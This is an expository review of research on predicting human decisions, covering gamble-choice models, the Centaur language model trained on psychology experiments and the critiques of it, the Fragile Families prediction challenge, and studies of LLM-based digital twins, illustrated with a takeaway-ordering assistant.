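Zhu and colleagues used random play as the naive guess and a neural network as a stand-in for the lowest achievable error. A model that scores 100 per cent predicts as well as the network, but not necessarily perfectly. Nash equilibrium scored 22 per cent. A model in which players dislike risk, make some mistakes and expect the other person to choose at random scored 82 per cent. The score rose to 97 per cent when the players' depth of reasoning, their own error rate and their beliefs about the other player's errors could all vary from game to game.

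Most of that last gain came from the error rates. If B is worth 16 points more than A, the formula for choice shares above predicts that 83 per cent of players will choose B when *η* is 0.1, but only 58 per cent when *η* is 0.02, as in a confusing game. The researchers built an index of how hard each game is and tested it on 500 new games with new players. People took longer over the games it rated as harder and were less sure of their answers, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so the index explained about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation between games in either measure.

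As with gambles, a single setting for everyone in every situation was not enough. An assistant that infers what a customer wants from their choices should treat those choices as weaker evidence when the options are complicated.

### Gambles described in words

Customers rarely see exact probabilities. A restaurant's page may call a dish "adventurous" or "a safe favourite", and customers have to guess how likely they are to enjoy it. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) studied 1,000 choices between lotteries whose numbers a language model had turned into words.

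In one example, the first option pays 1 for certain and the second pays 5 with probability 0.23 and otherwise 2. Anyone who sees the numbers should choose the second, since even its worse outcome pays more. The verbal descriptions called the first consistent but unlikely to bring a high reward, and the second suited to risk-takers who want excitement. Both descriptions were accurate, but someone who read only them could reasonably choose the first. For some descriptions, the language model had been told to stress a gamble's advantages or its disadvantages.

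About 31 people made each choice, and the models had to predict the share who picked each option in 100 choices kept for testing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, did best after the researchers trained it further on these choices and on choices between numerical gambles. Its predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 20 for a model that extracted BEAST's psychological features from the text. But on numerical gambles, BEAST-GB narrowly beat GPT-4o.

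With a miss of 10 points, GPT-4o was not far from the best possible score. If exactly half of all people would choose an option, the share who choose it in a random group of 31 will typically differ from half by 9 points. Even a perfect model of the population would therefore miss by about that much on an evenly split choice. Newer language models might get closer still, but a test of this size could detect little of the improvement.

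BEAST may have failed because people choose differently when they read words, or only because the researchers had not found a good way to turn words into BEAST's inputs. Either way, a language model can currently predict choices from ordinary descriptions better than a theory of gambles can.

### From shares of people to one person's dinner

Models can now predict people's average choices between gambles very accurately. The best models correctly predict which gamble most people will choose in about 85 per cent of new pairs, and some come close to the highest accuracy that the number of participants allows. Liang reports that in some simple cases, such as predicting how people price gambles with two possible outcomes, existing economic models do nearly as well as machine learning.

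People's average choices can be predictable even when individual choices are not. If an assistant knows that exactly 70 per cent of people will choose a sure $3,000 over a gamble, and so predicts that choice for every stranger, it will still be wrong about three in ten of them.

Beyond gambles, the main difficulty is knowing what to put into the model. Liang distinguishes between errors caused by a bad formula and errors caused by missing information, which no formula can fix. Our Friday customer's order history, for example, may not record how the app described the curry. Centaur, a language model trained on many psychology experiments, is meant to cover more kinds of decision, but it too can use only the information it receives.

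Predicting a choice between gambles also does not show what the person wants. Take someone who chooses the sure $3,000 over the 80 per cent chance of $4,000. If their utility is the square root of the amount, the sure money is better for them, and an assistant should take it. Under prospect theory, the gamble is worth slightly more to them at its stated probability (0.8 × 1,478 = 1,183, against 1,148), but they turn it down because they give that probability a weight of only 0.61. In BEAST, they may have turned it down because they pictured going home with nothing. The Allais switch counts against the square-root explanation but fits the other two. An assistant choosing for this person would still have to decide whether to respect their fear of ending up with nothing or correct for it as a mistake.

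## Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments

The models that won the gambling contests predict choices between gambles and little else. They cannot predict which items someone will forget from a shopping list, or how quickly a customer will notice that a restaurant has got worse. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover all such behaviour with one model. They further trained a language model on records of people taking part in psychology experiments and called the result Centaur. They say it can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words.

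### How the researchers built it

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers picked experiments with public data on every choice and rewrote each experiment by hand as text. Each record covers a participant's whole session, from the instructions to the last response.

In one experiment, 869 people chose over and over among four options labelled L, G, O and U, and tried to win as many points as possible. After the instructions, the record has one line per choice, such as "You press L and get 84.0 points." A participant's record in the preprint *Centaur* (2024) begins with these choices:

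| Choice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option pressed | L | G | O | U | G | G | L | L |
| Points | 84 | 90 | 53 | 24 | 92 | 78 | 71 | 75 |

This participant tried every option once, returned to the best one, and went back to L when G gave fewer points. To predict the ninth choice, Centaur reads everything before it and gives each letter a probability. The participant actually pressed G. Centaur was trained only to predict the responses, so it did not learn to write instructions or predict points.

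Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion adjustable numbers. The researchers left those numbers unchanged and added small corrections. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input **X** by a large table of numbers **W**, Centaur calculates **XW** + *α***XL**₁**L**₂, where **L**₁ and **L**₂ are narrow tables and *α* sets the strength of the correction. A **W** with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers, while the two narrow tables, each 8 numbers wide, hold 131,072 between them. The additions total 0.15 per cent of Llama's size, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

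### Predictions for new people and new tasks

The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored each prediction as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. A probability of 80 per cent gives a score of 0.22 and one of 50 per cent gives 0.69, so lower scores are better. The table shows average scores, with the equivalent probability in brackets.

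| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychological model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Same task, new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logic questions | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None |

The second test used the two-step task, in which a first choice affects which options come next. Psych-101 includes a version about spaceships looking for treasure, and the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The third test added an option to a familiar two-option task. The last test covered logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

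Centaur did better than the psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had a model to compare. The gain was modest, at about seven percentage points for new participants, and some of the psychological models were weak. In the three-option test, where lower scores are better, the psychological model scored 0.98, barely better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. For gambles, the researchers used a version of prospect theory, which scored 0.66 on the choices13k data according to the preprint, when a coin toss would have scored 0.69. BEAST or one of the neural networks from the contests would have been a stronger comparison. The psychological models also used one group of settings for everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit these models to each participant.

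### The claim about a unified theory

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Allen Newell called for unified theories of cognition, single theories that would cover memory, learning, decisions and everything else the mind does. Earlier attempts, such as the programs Soar and ACT-R, were built by hand from ideas about how the mind works. Binz and colleagues instead start with a model meant to predict behaviour in every domain, and see turning it into a theory as the next step.

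The preprint checks Centaur against twelve criteria that Newell set for such a theory and concludes that it meets nine. Some of these judgements are generous. The preprint counts "operate in real time" as met, although Centaur needs about 30 minutes to simulate a session that takes a person 20. It also counts "be realizable within the brain" as met because Centaur's internal activity helps to predict brain scans, though the researchers admit a clear gap between Centaur's design and a brain.

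Other scientists were divided. The psychologist Russ Poldrack told The New York Times, in *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, that no earlier model could do all these kinds of tasks the way a human subject does. According to Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Katherine Storrs, who studies vision with computer models, thought the paper made some sweeping claims that weren't justified but might prove useful in the long run.

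### How much comes from a participant's earlier choices

Centaur's input includes what a participant has already done, which helps it predict later choices because people repeat themselves. For choices13k and an experiment on choosing between money now and money later, Binz and colleagues estimated the best score any model could reach if it treated each choice separately. Centaur beat that score, but when it had to predict each choice without the earlier ones, it only matched the psychological models. Its lead over them in these two experiments therefore came from using the participant's history.

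Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found a similar pattern after separating the task description from the history. Centaur still beat the psychological models in some tests without the description, but lost to them in others without the history.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further and tampered with the instructions. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and tested it in three ways:

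- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.
- They deleted everything except the participant's responses, leaving a bare string of letters or other answers.

Without instructions, or with the false ones, Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks and the untrained Llama on two. With only the string of responses, it beat the psychological models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data. But it did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information they removed.

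Centaur's failure to follow the order to answer J is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. Centaur predicts what the participant will do next, and the record it was given showed a participant who kept pressing other keys. A person asked to guess that participant's next move would also soon stop guessing J. A fairer test would look only at the first response, before the participant has disobeyed.

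The psychological models were also easy to beat here. In one of the four tasks, people accept or reject trees for a garden, so a coin toss would score 0.69 (lower is better). The psychological model did worse, scoring 0.91 in the preprint. A model that saw only a participant's earlier accepts and rejects could beat that just by picking up that the participant accepts most trees.

Live Science asked Centaur's creators about the study for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but they had not replied by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the site that four tasks could not refute the whole programme, but that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof.

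An assistant whose model relied this heavily on history might keep forecasting curry even after the customer had told it about a new diet.

### Letting the model act on its own

A model can predict a person's choices well one step at a time and still behave nothing like a person when it has to generate a whole sequence of choices itself. Suppose a customer orders curry on nine Fridays in a row, then cooks on the next nine. The rule "same as last Friday" gets 16 of the 17 forecasts right. But if the rule has to generate the whole history from the first order, it produces curry every Friday and never the switch to cooking.

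Binz and colleagues tested Centaur by feeding its own choices back into it. In the horizon task, people choose between two options with unknown payoffs and have either one free choice or six. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8. Centaur also explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found a poorer match between Centaur and people. People given six choices explore more than people given one, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur showed no such difference on its own, and its choices did not improve over the six rounds as people's do. The two teams measured exploration differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Centaur could also earn as many points as people while spreading its good choices differently over the rounds.

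The clearest failure was in a task with two options, one paying out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After 50 choices, the payout rates swapped without warning. People notice within several choices and switch. Over 32 simulated runs, Centaur shifted only weakly to the better option. In some runs it pressed the same button to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less well than Centaur but switched more convincingly. The choices used to test prediction came from a simple learning program, not people, but the failure to switch does not depend on that.

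Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a hidden sorting rule that later changes. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, predicted people less well than a model made for it, and made far more mistakes than people do when it played by itself. The team, which had advice from Binz on using the model, concludes that Centaur is not yet a reliable stand-in for participants. That matters because Binz and colleagues suggest using it to try out experiments before running them on people.

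### A memory with no human limits

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur never faced a severe test, meaning one that a wrong model would probably fail. They argue that a high average score does not show whether Centaur reproduces the particular effects that psychologists use to choose between theories. In 2023, Bowers and his co-authors called for the same kind of testing for image-recognition networks that other researchers believed could see as people do, according to Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026).

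They then tested the model's memory. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Science reported that Centaur recalled as many as 256. Its reaction times also differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Bowers and colleagues add that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions.

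Psych-101 does include a test of memory for digits, and Centaur predicted new participants' responses much better than the psychological model did. But those participants saw lists like those in the training data, and few if any can have seen a list of hundreds of digits. Testing Centaur on them therefore could not have shown that it lacks the human limit on memory. A theory in which people have a small memory store would have predicted that they fail on long lists, even without examples of such failures.

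The evidence on response times is more mixed. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's uncertainty about each response to predict how long people took to make it. This accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in response times, compared with 75 per cent for Llama and 77 per cent for the psychological models. All three figures include adjustments for factors such as some participants being slower than others, so the gap between them matters more than their size. Centaur's uncertainty seems to reflect which choices people find hard, even though the model does not share human limits on speed.

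An assistant with the same gap might read out thirty items of a shopping list as if the customer could remember them all. Its developer could fix that with one sentence about human memory, but would first have to know that the assistant didn't account for this limit.

### Newer models and more data

Binz told Whalen, in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, that outside researchers needed to validate Centaur. Several groups have since built on it or tested it. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained fourteen language models on Psych-101. With small corrections, a model needed 8 billion parameters to match a rebuilt Centaur on new participants. With larger corrections, it needed only 0.6 billion, less than a hundredth of Llama's 70 billion. Bigger models kept their advantage only on tasks outside Psych-101. So predicting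 new participants in familiar experiments requires little of a large language model's general knowledge, and tests on new tasks are better evidence that Centaur has learned something general about people.

Centaur's training dataset, Psych-101, now has a larger successor. Psych-201 has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people and includes studies of children and of different cultures, which Psych-101 largely lacked. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced the dataset and used it to show that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant also makes it less like people. Binz and colleagues had seen a hint of this, since none of three versions of Llama that other developers had trained for different purposes predicted people better than the original. A company may therefore need separate models for talking to its customers and predicting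 their behaviour.

Other projects train on more than laboratory choices. *OdysSim* (2026) combines Psych-101 with chatbot conversations, film dialogue and tennis press conferences. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) includes results from 63 studies in five management and psychology journals in its training data, and holds back another 15 from those journals for testing. Holding back whole studies is a harder test than holding back participants. But if published effects are as inflated as the SCORE replications suggest, such a model could learn the inflated sizes and score well by predicting them.

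*Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's behaviour in another. This is closer to what our assistant has to do when a customer who has only ordered dinner asks for help with a budget.

### Whether an unreadable model can explain anything

Centaur has billions of parameters, and nobody can extract a theory of the mind by reading them. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against what they call the ascription fallacy, the inference that a system which gives the same answers as people must produce them in the same way. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but we learn little about how a bird flies by studying an aeroplane's engines. They argue that because Centaur was trained to match people's answers, we should expect a good match whatever process produces it.

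They support this with an experiment on the two-step task. Other language models, which had no training on the task and could only look up a description of it, fit human choices almost as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's training matched brain scans about as well as Centaur did. If quite different systems can match human choices and brain scans, such a match is weak evidence that any of them works like a mind.

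The criticism applies more to Centaur's publicity than to the paper. *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, a press release from the team's own institute, Helmholtz Munich, presents Centaur as combining transparent explanation with reliable prediction. Binz and colleagues leave the theory to later work, and in the paper they try to get a readable explanation out of the model.

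The researchers chose an experiment in which people compared two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of known reliability. They first asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to describe the participants' strategy. It suggested that people pick the product with more good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better.

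They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the formula had predicted badly. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings but a better expert behind it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a blend of two rules. Suppose only the best of four critics likes curry house A, and only the two worst like curry house B. One rule counts critics and favours B by 2 to 1. The other halves the weight of each successive critic (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) and favours A by 1 to 0.375. If a customer gives the halving rule 70 per cent of the weight, A wins by 0.7 × 0.625 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.14. At 50 per cent, B wins by 0.19.

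The blended formula scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and anyone can read it. This is a useful way to find out what a theory has missed, and it worked with fewer than 100 participants. But the researchers designed the blend to fix errors they had seen in these data and then scored it on the same data, so the formula still needs to be tested on new people.

Binz and colleagues' interpretation of the formula is also open to dispute. They take it to show that people combine two simple rules instead of weighting each expert's rating and adding the results, but a blend of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With a 70 per cent blend, the experts' weights are 1, 0.65, 0.475 and 0.3875, and a customer who trusted them to those degrees would make the same choices. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need other evidence, such as which ratings people look at first.

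Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. A developer could likewise use a better Centaur to test a reminder on simulated customers before sending it to real ones. Finding out what the customers want is harder, because in most of Psych-101 the instructions gave participants their goal, such as winning points, and training rewarded Centaur for predicting their mistakes as much as their successes.

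## How well particular people can be predicted

An assistant that helps someone cut down on takeaways has to be right about that person. Most findings in psychology describe groups, and even Centaur, which predicts individual choices, relies partly on what the same person has just done in the same task. Researchers have measured in several ways how well group results and personal records predict what an individual will do.

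### True of the group and false of its members

A developer might test a Friday reminder and find that it cuts takeaway orders by an average of one a month per customer. That average could be correct without describing any customer, because half of them might order three fewer while the other half, annoyed by the reminder, order one more.

A relationship between two quantities can even reverse. Here three customers record their exercise sessions and takeaways over two weeks:

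| Customer | Sessions, week 1 | Takeaways, week 1 | Sessions, week 2 | Takeaways, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Chloe | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

A researcher who surveyed all three customers in either week would find a correlation of −1 between exercise and takeaways, because the customers who exercise more order fewer. Yet each customer orders one more takeaway in the week they exercise more, perhaps because exercise leaves them no time to cook. If an assistant relied on the survey and told Asha, Ben or Chloe to exercise more to cut down on takeaways, the advice would backfire.

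*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) gives a real case where a pattern across people reverses within each person. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when speeding up. Group results carry over to individuals only if the process is *ergodic*, which requires it to be the same for everyone and its average and variance to stay constant over time. Because people differ and change, few psychological processes are likely to meet both conditions.

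Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six datasets in which researchers had measured the same people many times. In one, 78 people rated feelings such as fear, and behaviour such as avoiding activities, four times a day for 30 days. With such data, researchers can calculate correlations for the group, using everybody's first entries, then everybody's second entries, and so on, or for one person, using all of that person's entries. The average correlations from the two methods agreed to some degree, but the variance around them was two to four times larger for individuals than for groups. Some of that gap is expected, because each group calculation uses the same people again a few hours later. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, fear and avoidance always went together when Fisher and colleagues compared people with one another. But within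 single individuals the link was sometimes absent, and a few people tended to approach things when they were afraid.

*Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* reports that people with mood disorders have higher levels of the hormone cortisol on average, but when researchers followed 30 individuals, the link between mood and cortisol varied greatly from person to person.

Psychology's most dependable experiments may be the least useful for predicting what a particular person will do. *The reliability paradox* points out that an experiment produces a robust group effect when people respond to it in much the same way, so its results contain little information about how one person differs from another.

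### The Fragile Families Challenge

If group findings are a poor guide to individuals, a forecaster could instead collect a lot of information about each person and use an algorithm to find patterns in it. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, using data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of American children since their birth around 2000.

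The organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families. The data ran from the child's birth to age nine and came from interviews with parents, teachers and children, from psychological tests, and from visits to the home. For half the families, contestants also saw six outcomes from when the child was 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been through an eviction
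- how much material hardship the household faced
- whether the main carer had lost a job
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training

They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families, and 160 teams sent in valid entries.

The organisers scored each entry by how much of the variance it explained in these other families. The best entries explained about 20 per cent for grades and material hardship, and about 5 per cent for the other four outcomes. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, explaining 20 per cent of the variance reduces the typical error by about 11 per cent, and explaining 5 per cent reduces it by less than 3 per cent.

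The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education, all at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best entries, some using thousands of variables, were only somewhat better than this model, and many were worse. The teams used quite different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The teams also predicted the same families badly, mostly those far from the average, such as those where a child's grades were unusually high or low.

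Social scientists had published more than 750 articles using the same data, many of them meant to explain how children's lives develop. Salganik and colleagues offer three ways to reconcile this research with the poor predictions. Researchers may understand much less than they thought, prediction may be a bad measure of understanding, or their understanding may be correct but incomplete because it doesn't explain why lives are so hard to predict. The second has some merit, since a true explanation need not yield good predictions. But a social worker who has to decide about one family needs a prediction, and judging by the contest, it would often be wrong.

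### What the records had missed

To find out why, some of the same researchers interviewed 40 of the families, including many in which the child's grades were far above or below the best entry's prediction (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*).

They divide prediction error into a part that comes from missing information and a part that comes from a poor formula, much as Liang does for economic models. If two customers with identical records go on to order ten takeaways and six, the best possible forecast for both is eight, which has an average squared error of 4. The researchers call this *irreducible error*. A program that forecasts nine has squared errors of 1 and 9, which average 5. The additional 1 is *learning error*, which more training data or a better algorithm could remove.

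The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. Some events happened too late to be in the data. Bella's father died after she was nine, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles reported grades of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, against a predicted 3.15, for a term in which he attended an online school from the basement and often played video games. Other events happened early enough, but no survey asked about them. When Lola was small, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning. Her grades were 3.75, against a predicted 3.04. Some answers were too coarse. Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option on the form, but her mother sometimes put her out of the house or called the police. Her grades were 1.25, against a predicted 2.71.

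These explanations were made after the event. The main interviewers did not know the predicted or actual grades, but the families knew how things had turned out, and other children lose a parent or play games in the basement without failing at school. The interviews also did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have fixed the predictions, because the details that seemed to matter were different in each family. Adding every such detail to the survey could reduce irreducible error but make learning error worse. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, they would allow 2^12,942 combinations, and contestants had 2,121 families to learn from.

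"Irreducible" here means irreducible with these data. A survey could have asked about Lola's neighbour, and someone forecasting Bella's grades one year ahead instead of six would have known about her father. A takeaway assistant has both advantages, because it forecasts Friday's dinner on Monday and can ask what has changed.

### Digital twins

A language model may need fewer cases to learn from, because its training text already describes many lives. A *digital twin* is a language model that receives data about a particular person and answers questions as that person would. Companies sell twins to market researchers as a replacement for surveys, and one start-up in the field, Simile, recently raised $100 million.

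*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for twins. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, first about their life stories and then about their views on current issues. They then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and took it again two weeks later. A language model read each transcript and filled in the survey as that person.

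The first version of the study reported that the twins matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses, this is a ratio and does not mean 85 per cent of the answers were right. Park and colleagues have since rewritten the study using Claude Opus 5.5, and the new version gives the underlying figures. The last column below divides each by 79.5 per cent, the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

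| Source of the predicted answer | Correct | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin given age, gender and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

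The twin's accuracy is a real achievement, though a smaller one than "85 per cent" suggests, because someone who knew nothing about the participants could score 75 per cent on this scale by always giving the most common answer. Only the last 25 points measure knowledge of the individual. With the interview, the twin gains about half of those points, and with the interview and survey answers together it gains about two-thirds.

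Park and colleagues also examined how the twins made their predictions. In the interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four more. A participant who mentions studying full time, for instance, probably has no supervisor at work.

Interviews did not help predict behaviour when money was at stake. Participants played five games in which they could share money, trust a stranger or cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given the interview and survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. People were therefore fairly consistent in how they played, but two hours of interview about their lives did not help the model predict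 their choices. An assistant that learns about a customer mostly from what the customer says may have the same problem.

### Nineteen new studies

The General Social Survey may be an easy test because language models have read so much about it. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on subjects including politics, privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 earlier questions on topics including personality, reasoning and finances, then asked both the people and their twins the new questions.

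The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the people's answers and the twins' for each of 164 outcomes.

| Information the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
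| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers added almost no accuracy beyond what the demographic facts provided. They did help the model tell people apart, but the correlation was only 0.197, which explains about 4 per cent of the variance. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got the correlation above 0.232. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur builds on an older model.

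The twins' answers varied less than people's did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those the model gave when it wasn't simulating a particular person than to those of the person it was meant to simulate. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They were also better informed and more rational than people, and more favourable to technologies such as hiring algorithms.

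One comparison suggests that the twins were sometimes reproducing published findings. People tend to keep the option they have by default. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a new one the researchers designed. A twin that reproduces a famous bias may therefore reflect only what textbooks report about people in general.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

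Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how twins can look so good on accuracy and so poor on correlation. They do it by taking answers apart. Suppose customers rate dishes from 0 to 100, and one of them gives curry 85 in March and 75 in April:

| Part of the answer | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of curry by all customers | 60 | 60 |
| This customer's habit of rating every dish highly | +5 | +5 |
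| This customer's liking for curry in particular | +15 | +15 |
| Noise | +5 | −5 |
| Answer | 85 | 75 |

Everything below the first row is the customer's deviation from the average. The habit of giving high ratings and the liking for curry are *stable signal* because they appear both times, and the rest of the deviation is noise.

Nobody can reliably separate these parts from one customer's two answers, but researchers can estimate their typical size if many people answer many questions twice. Ahn and colleagues used data in which about 2,000 people answered the same set of 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart (some questions had several versions, and each person saw one). They subtracted the average answer to each question and correlated the first set of deviations with the second. Because the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other, only the stable part makes the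 two sets correlate, and the correlation gives the stable share of the variance without squaring. It was 0.612, so 61.2 per cent of the variance in the deviations was stable signal and 38.8 per cent noise. Of the 61.2 points of stable signal, 54.8 were specific to particular questions and 6.4 came from people's general tendency to answer high or low.

The twins' predictions explained 5.28 per cent of the variance in the deviations, out of the 61.2 per cent that could in principle be explained. The person's own earlier answer recovered 58 per cent of the stable question-specific part, such as the customer's 15 extra points for curry, and the twin recovered about 10 per cent. The earlier answer recovered less than 100 per cent because it contains noise too.

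A twin can miss nearly all of what distinguishes a person and still be accurate, because most people are not very far from the average. Ahn and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a person's answer to a question by averaging other people's answers. It was more accurate than the twins in all four datasets, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. In the data with repeated answers, the rule's accuracy was 92.6 per cent of people's consistency with their own earlier answers, and the twins' was 89.0 per cent. A twin described as "89 per cent as accurate as the person" can therefore do worse than a rule that uses no personal information.

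The comparison is a little unfair to the twins, because the rule needs real answers to the same question, which a company asking a new question doesn't have. It also leaves out Park and colleagues' twins, because their data are not public. Those twins beat the most common answer by 10 to 13 points, probably because the interviews covered the survey's subjects, such as work, family, religion and politics. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data. The twins recovered 13.4 of 55.7 points of question-specific signal on ten questions about support for particular policies, but only 0.4 of 49.7 on 29 questions about other things. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) report that, for twins completing a personality questionnaire, a small selection of relevant facts about the person worked almost as well as everything on file.

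### Longer descriptions and further training

If relevance matters most, a longer description will often add little. In the 19-study data, the twins explained 0.10 per cent of the variance in deviations with no description, 2.19 per cent with demographic facts and 4.44 per cent with the full record. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help, and neither did switching to any of the other models tested.

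Training a model further on people's answers made each twin a poorer match for the person it represented. In the 19 studies, the question-specific signal the twins recovered fell from 4.31 points to 1.71, and in the data with repeated answers it fell from 5.67 points to 0.52. Before this training, the twins' answers in the 19 studies varied only 63 per cent as much as people's. Afterwards they varied almost as much, so a developer who checked only the overall spread of answers would have thought the training a success.

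Park and colleagues, by contrast, found that further training raised an open model's accuracy on the General Social Survey from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. But the model had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on. This kind of overlap made a large difference in a third dataset, of 210 experiments. A model trained on 170 of them explained 7.57 per cent of the variance in deviations in those 170, but only 0.73 per cent in the other 40.

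### What simulated people are good for

The twins are more promising for predicting averages. Across 133 questions from the 19 studies, their average answers correlated at 0.77 with people's, so they mostly showed which statements people agree with more. The exact figures were less accurate. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average typically missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which is roughly the error you would get from averaging the answers of ten real people.

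Simulations designed to predict averages do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and gets the direction of differences between groups right 84 per cent of the time. On unseen questions from surveys like those in its training data, about 4.5 per cent of its answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution. Using the national figures for every group, a good simple guess, would give 5.6 per cent, so the simulation improves on it by only about one answer in a hundred.

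A developer could also experiment on simulated customers, for example by trying 20 reminders on them and keeping the best few for a real trial. In five published experiments, Park and colleagues' twins were good at telling the larger effects from the smaller ones, but they overestimated their size, typically by a factor of 4.9 even with the interview and survey answers. The developer could therefore use the simulation to choose which reminders to test, but not to estimate how many more people would cook.

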